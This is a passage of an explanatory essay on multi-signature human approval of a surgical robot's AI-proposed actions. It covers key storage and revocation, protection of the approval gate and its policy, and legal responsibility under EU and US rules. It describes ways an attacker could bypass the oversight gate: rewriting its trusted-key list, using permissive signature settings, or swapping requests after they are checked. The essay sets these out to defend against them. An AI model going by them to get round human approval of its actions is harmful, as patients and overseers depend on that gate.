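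Text is easier to protect than images. Three uncompromised devices could all show "at least 4 millimetres from the duct" while a compromised computer sent them the same false picture. A direct cable from the camera to one approver's screen, bypassing the planner's computer, would protect that approver against altered images.

The devices should also come from different suppliers, and the number of suppliers needed depends on the quorum. If two of the three approvers used the same model, one flaw in that model could produce both approvals needed under a 2-of-3 rule. To prevent this, the hospital would need three suppliers, or a gate that rejects two approvals from the same model. Using three suppliers means more training and software updates, while the stricter gate leaves fewer valid pairs of approvers when someone is absent.

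### Storing, replacing and revoking keys

A private key in an ordinary file is easy to steal. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. A smart card or security chip prevents this kind of copying because it signs internally and never releases the key.

A card left unlocked in a reader would protect the key from theft, but malicious software could still use the card to sign something. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. The approver's device should therefore show each request and require a deliberate press before signing it.

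Ganesan's design also includes a counter that goes up with each signature, which can reveal a copied key. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's key after signature 57. The thief and the assistant will then each produce a signature numbered 58. When the gate receives the second one, it revokes the key, because the repeated number means that two devices are using it. The thief's first signature would still have counted, so the counter limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two approvers can still approve actions after the revocation.

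Enrolling an approver needs as much protection as approving a burn. If one administrator could add approvers alone, that administrator could invent two people and satisfy a 2-of-3 rule. Two staff members from different departments should therefore check each new approver's identity and sign the new entry. Even with these checks, a quorum can't stop collusion or the coercion of every required approver. Schrock acknowledges this and forbids implementers from claiming otherwise.

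Outdated roster entries are a less obvious danger. Suppose ten people have left the surgical team but their keys remain on the roster. A thief can now use any two of 13 keys instead of any two of three. If each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.03 to 0.7 percent, which removes most of the benefit over a single key. The roster for an operation should list only the people assigned to it.

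Shift changes are the usual reason to edit that roster. If the assistant goes home halfway through an operation, the two remaining approvers could sign an update that removes the assistant and adds the replacement in one step. The gate should then cancel any unused approvals, since the new assistant hasn't seen what they were for. Lending the replacement the old assistant's card would be quicker, but the gate would then record the replacement's decisions as the old assistant's.

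A lost card leaves two usable keys, so the 2-of-3 rule becomes 2-of-2 until the hospital replaces it. With the earlier figures, the chance that enough approvers are available falls from 99.3 to 90.3 percent. The hospital could keep blank cards near the operating theatre and enrol one when needed. Backing up the private key itself would be a mistake, because a thief could then steal either the card or the copy.

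Another remedy is to lower the threshold over time. In Ray and Saraswathi's model, this is usually best for Bitcoin owners, who may lose keys over many years but still need to reach their money. If thieves gain access much faster than the owner loses it, the threshold should rise instead. A hospital can replace a lost key within minutes, so it has little reason to lower its threshold.

A stolen card is more urgent, because a thief can use it at any gate that still accepts it. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, an operator revokes a key by deleting a file on each robot's computer. The researchers consider this adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. Their software also has no command for replacing a key, so the operator has to distribute the new one, sign every package again and delete the old one by hand. All 1,000 attacks with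 a removed key failed under each rule, but only because the robot's list of trusted keys was already up to date.

A gate without a network connection can't receive notice that a key has been stolen. Schrock notes that checking approvals offline doesn't show whether a key is still valid. The roster can be set to expire, for instance after 12 hours, so that a stolen key stops working even if no revocation message arrives. A shorter limit protects better against theft but increases the risk that the roster expires during a long operation while the network is down.

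Revoking a key should be easier than enrolling one, just as stopping the current should be easier than starting it. An approver who loses a card should be able to suspend it with one phone call. But the hospital has to verify the caller, because an attacker who could suspend two keys would block every request under a 2-of-3 rule.

### Protecting the gate and its policy

An attacker who controls the gate doesn't need any keys. They could change the required number of approvals from two to one, add false approvers to the roster, or replace the software with a version that accepts everything.

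*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* describes a small demonstration in which three robot computers refused a package from an untrusted publisher. The researchers then added that publisher's key to the trusted list on one computer, as an attacker with access to its files could. That computer accepted the package, while the other two still refused. Keeping separate lists limited the damage to one site, but the researchers acknowledge that no check inside the gate can stop someone who can already rewrite its list. They suggest recording every change to the list and sending a signed copy of the record elsewhere, which would reveal a change but not prevent it.

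By default, the same software only warns about unsigned packages. It refuses them if an operator turns on a strict setting, and another option skips the check for a single installation. These options are convenient during development, but on a surgical robot an attacker could use them to bypass the signature check. The surgical gate should have no permissive setting, and the emergency override should be the only way to act with fewer approvals.

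An attacker might also change the request between the check and the action. The package software reads each file into memory once, then checks and installs that same copy, so nobody can swap the file in between. The surgical gate should likewise take the power and duration from the request it checked, not from a second message sent by the planner.

Thieves have targeted the power to change the rules at least twice in recent years. The next large case after Bybit was the theft of about 285 million dollars from Drift Protocol, a digital-currency exchange, in April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited people's trust. In Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), the exchange describes a rapid takeover of its Security Council's administrative powers.

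A hospital should therefore make changing the policy harder than approving the robot's next action. If any two approvers could sign a new policy during an operation, the policy would be no better protected than a single burn. The hospital could set the gate to accept policy changes only between operations, after a 24-hour delay, with signatures from the surgical, computing and patient-safety departments. The delay would give someone who didn't sign a chance to notice the change and object. It would not apply to roster updates, which the team may need during an operation, or to revoking a stolen key.

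Software updates need similar care, because one bad update could disable every check. The gate could require signatures from both the manufacturer and the hospital before installing an update, and the hospital could try it on a test machine first. The gate's computer should be in a locked case and have no account that the planner's administrators can use.

The generator should also have a limit that no message can change, such as a maximum of 30 watts that a technician can raise only by opening the case. An attacker who controlled the gate, the policy and all three keys could still burn the bile duct at 15 watts, but could not raise the power to 200 watts.

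## What do the signatures prove about responsibility?

A valid signature shows only that a particular private key signed a particular digest. Suppose a burn injures the bile duct, and the log contains valid signatures from the operating and assisting surgeons. If the family's lawyer wants to argue that both surgeons looked at the duct and decided to burn next to it, the lawyer will need evidence beyond the signatures.

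### Five claims about one approval

| Claim | What a valid signature and an intact log show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's key signed this request | The signature proves this | The full request, to recompute its digest |
| The surgeon used the key | The hospital registered the key in the surgeon's name | Enrolment records, rules on cards and codes, video of the room |
| The surgeon saw the right information | The text that the device should have displayed | The camera image, the device's software version, tests of its screen |
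| The surgeon judged the burn to be sound | The vote, its time and any written reason | The surgeon's own account, training records |
| The robot did what the surgeon approved | The gate's release and the power and duration that the generator reported | Independent measurements, video of the instrument, examination of the tissue |

Each claim can be false even if all the claims above it are true. Suppose the key did produce the signature, and each of the other four claims is 95 percent likely to be true if the ones above it are. The chance that all four are true is $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, so the lawyer's argument would be wrong about nearly one approval in five. The 95 percent is invented, but with any figure below 100 percent, each added claim lowers the chance that all of them are true.

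Approvers can lend their cards and codes, so video of the assistant's hands during signing would be better evidence of who signed than a hospital rule against lending.

An approver may also sign a false statement. The example request places the vessel at least 4 millimetres from the duct, but a compromised display or a mislabelled image could mislead every approver about that distance. If the digest covers a hash of the camera image, investigators can later identify the exact image the approvers should have seen, but they can't tell whether anyone looked at it.

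The times in the log are some evidence of how carefully people read the request. In the earlier example, the operating surgeon approved two seconds after the request appeared, and the assisting surgeon took 21 seconds. This is strong evidence that the operating surgeon didn't read carefully, but only weak evidence that the assisting surgeon did, because the assistant may have spent most of that time freeing a hand.

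A careful judgement can also be mistaken. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues) cites a 2003 report that surgeons' perceptual shortcuts led to bile duct injuries in keyhole gallbladder removal. A surgeon who writes "duct clear of the jaws" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. The test in malpractice law is whether a reasonably competent surgeon would have acted the same way in similar circumstances, and a signature can't establish that.

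Even proof that the robot malfunctioned may not be enough to establish responsibility. In *I Did It My Way*, Bonaci, Alva and colleagues describe an American case, Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital, in which a surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the surgeon switched to manual instruments. The patient later had blood in his urine and sued the manufacturer and the hospital. The appeals court found no evidence from which a jury could infer that the alleged malfunction had caused his injuries. In the bile duct example, the log might show that the generator delivered 30 watts instead of 15, but the family would still need medical evidence that the extra power did the damage.

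### Identifying operators by their movements

In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues proposed an "operator signature" for surgeons who control a robot over a network. It is a mathematical model of how one person handles the controls, and it uses no cryptographic key.

The software records the positions and speeds of the controls and the robot's instruments, the forces that the surgeon applies, and the time between messages. It fits a model to these data, then repeatedly predicts what the surgeon will do next. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted measurement, $y_t$ the actual one and $\varepsilon$ the permitted difference, the software accepts the operator while

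$$|y_t - \hat{y}_t| \le \varepsilon$$

and otherwise reports an anomaly. The model has to come from the surgeon's earlier operations. A model built only from the first minutes of the same operation could show that the same person was still at the controls, but not who that person was.

Checking more often reveals an impostor sooner, but Bonaci and colleagues warn that it may make the checks less reliable. It also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the software checked once a minute and wrongly rejected the right surgeon in 1 percent of checks, a two-hour operation would produce 1.2 false alarms on average.

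The proposal assumes that every operator has a unique way of moving, but the research it cites supports this only indirectly. In that research, models built from the forces and movements of ten surgeons removing gallbladders differed significantly between novices and experts. Telling two experienced surgeons apart is probably much harder.

| | Cryptographic signature | Movement-based operator signature |
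|---|---|---|
| What it connects | A private key and one exact request | A person and a style of movement over time |
| Result | Valid or invalid | A closer or looser match |
| Main weakness | Someone else may use the key | Fatigue, the patient or the type of operation may change the movements |
| If someone copies it | The hospital can issue a new key | The surgeon can't easily adopt a new way of moving |
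| Evidence of a decision | A vote on the request | None |

Movement data could help with questions that a cryptographic signature does not answer. Bonaci and colleagues imagine a robot that partly fails while the surgeon keeps operating. Slowing down or pressing more gently after the fault would suggest that the surgeon had noticed it. This could matter in an American court, because a manufacturer that adequately warned the doctor may have a defence against the patient's claim. The movements might also show that a surgeon was tired. A judge would first have to decide whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence.

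The method could also help show who was using the surgeon's card. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that someone else used it. If the movements match the surgeon's, and such a match is ten times as likely from the surgeon as from another person, that chance falls to about 2.4 percent. But this works only for the person steering the robot. A supervisor who presses one button produces almost no movement to analyse, and neither does a surgeon who watches the robot carry out its own plan.

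### Legal rules on approvals and logs

The European Union's AI Act sets a specific number of people for human oversight only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, so it doesn't require several people to approve a surgical action. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

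This rule is looser than the quorums described earlier. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two people may be the person operating the system. EP-QUORUM, by contrast, excludes whoever initiated the action. Article 14 also doesn't mention cryptographic signatures.

Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems in general to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. The article doesn't require more than one overseer for surgery.

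The Act's rule on logs follows the same pattern. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must identify the people who verified a result. A hash-chained approval log for a surgical robot would record far more than Article 12 requires.

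These duties don't apply to surgical robots yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the delays agreed in 2026, they start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Those products include medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics.

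Some AI components of a surgical robot may not count as high-risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delays, narrow "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They exclude software that only automates work or assists the user. A program that monitors the distance to the duct would probably qualify as a safety component, but a manufacturer might argue that its planner only automates the surgeon's work. The planner might still count as high-risk because, according to White & Case's summary, the category also includes AI that is otherwise subject to the listed product laws.

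The same regulation provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law, including medical-device law, already protects people equally well. Before the final text appeared, Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) expected AI medical devices to remain under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could change this again by amending the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Arnold & Porter, the proposal would make device law the main regime for AI medical devices.

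Hashimoto and colleagues describe a framework that the US FDA adapted in 2019 for medical software that uses machine learning. Scrutiny increases with how much the software's output influences treatment and how serious the patient's condition is. They mention no FDA or European device rule on how many clinicians must approve an action. The FDA framework also lets a manufacturer plan certain updates in advance and make them without a new application. The software that proposed a burn in March may therefore have changed by the time an investigator examines it in June, so the approval log should record the planner's version.

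A hospital in the United States would also need legal advice on 21 CFR Part 11, the federal rules on electronic records and signatures, before relying on the log as an official record.

### Signed mandates as legal acts

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, tries to give signed permissions a clearer legal meaning. A person or organisation signs a mandate that lists what an AI agent may do, and a program between the agent and its tools checks each action against the mandate. Racioppi models the mandate on the Italian civil-law contract of the same name, under which one party acts for another, so that lawyers and auditors will recognise how delegation and revocation work.

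The mandate classifies each action as one the agent may perform automatically, only after a human confirms it, or not at all. Racioppi connects these classes to the oversight duties in Article 14 and connects the program's hash-chained log to Article 12. The mandate's most useful feature for surgery is that it identifies who decided that a type of action could run without confirmation. If a hospital manager had signed a mandate allowing unattended burns near the duct, the record would include the manager's name along with the surgeons'.

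The log could also carry qualified timestamps, which come from providers that meet EU standards. Under EU law, such a timestamp creates a presumption that the record is intact. This presumption would help the family if the hospital disputed the log's contents, but it would not show that the surgeons had read the request. Racioppi acknowledges that a mandate limits an agent's authority but can't replace human judgement.

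Mandato also allows ratification, in which the person or organisation behind the mandate approves an action after the system has denied it or sent it to a human. The program adds the later approval to the log without changing the earlier entries. In surgery, a signature added after an emergency burn could show that someone accepted responsibility for it, but not that anyone else had checked the duct beforehand.

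Racioppi calls the legal comparison indicative and not legal advice, and notes that treating a mandate as an act of delegation is not settled law. The system was still being built, and the paper gives a plan for testing it instead of results. The plan includes measuring how often people abandon a confirmation request.

### Who is responsible for an approved burn?

Supporters argue that named signatures make responsibility traceable. An approver can't easily claim later that someone else made the decision, and a supervisor who refused has proof of the refusal. Surgeons may accept this more readily than other professionals. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interview-style studies in which surgeons generally saw themselves as the "captain of the ship", with ultimate responsibility for the patient, although they recognised that AI complicates this.

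Opponents argue that signatures can spread responsibility among people who had little control. The assisting surgeon didn't choose the planner's training data, the hospital's staffing or the number of seconds allowed for a decision, but might sign the log 30 times in one operation. The people who made those choices don't appear in it. After an injury, the manufacturer could point out that two qualified surgeons had approved the burn.

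A quorum also makes it harder to say whose approval mattered. If exactly two people sign under a 2-of-3 rule, each can truthfully say that the burn also needed the other's signature. If all three sign, each can say that it would have happened without their own signature.

Approvers have reason to worry about existing law. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors have to verify critical information themselves. Refusing an AI's advice may not protect doctors either. In a survey of the public that the paper cites, respondents did not blame clinicians any less for a bad outcome if the clinicians had rejected an AI's recommendation to depart from standard care.

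The manufacturer's instructions could add to the problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. A manufacturer could tell approvers to verify the anatomy, the instrument and the settings before every signature, even though nobody could do this properly in six seconds. Each hurried signature would then be evidence against the approver, even though the procedure was at fault.

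But an approver's signature doesn't remove anyone else's legal duties. A developer can still be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a missing warning, and a hospital can be liable for using an unsuitable system or failing to update it. Bonaci and colleagues describe an Arizona case, Mohler v. St. Luke's Medical Center, in which a patient's small intestine was perforated during a robotic gallbladder removal. The patient claimed that the hospital had not properly checked the surgeon's qualifications to use the robot, which a log of who approved each movement would not have settled. In 2008 an appeals court allowed the claim to continue.

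Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the wider problem with a bile duct injury that results from five failures in a row: two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. A log of approvals alone would record only the surgeon's failure, so investigators would have the most detailed evidence about the surgeon, even if the earlier failures had made that mistake likely.

The objection about misplaced blame is therefore strong when the log covers only the operating room, but a hospital can weaken it by recording more. The people who chose the planner, set the quorum and approved the staffing should sign those decisions too. The log should also show what training each approver had completed and any warnings staff had raised about the system.

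Each approver should sign a specific statement, such as "I checked that the duct is outside the jaws" or "I checked the instrument and the power". Otherwise, a court might assume that an assistant who checked only the instrument had also judged the anatomy. At least two people should still sign the statement about the duct.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that suppliers of AI systems may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses in their contracts to pass risk to hospitals. A hospital should refuse any clause that treats a surgeon's approval of one burn as acceptance of defects in the planner, because the surgeon had no way to inspect the planner before signing.
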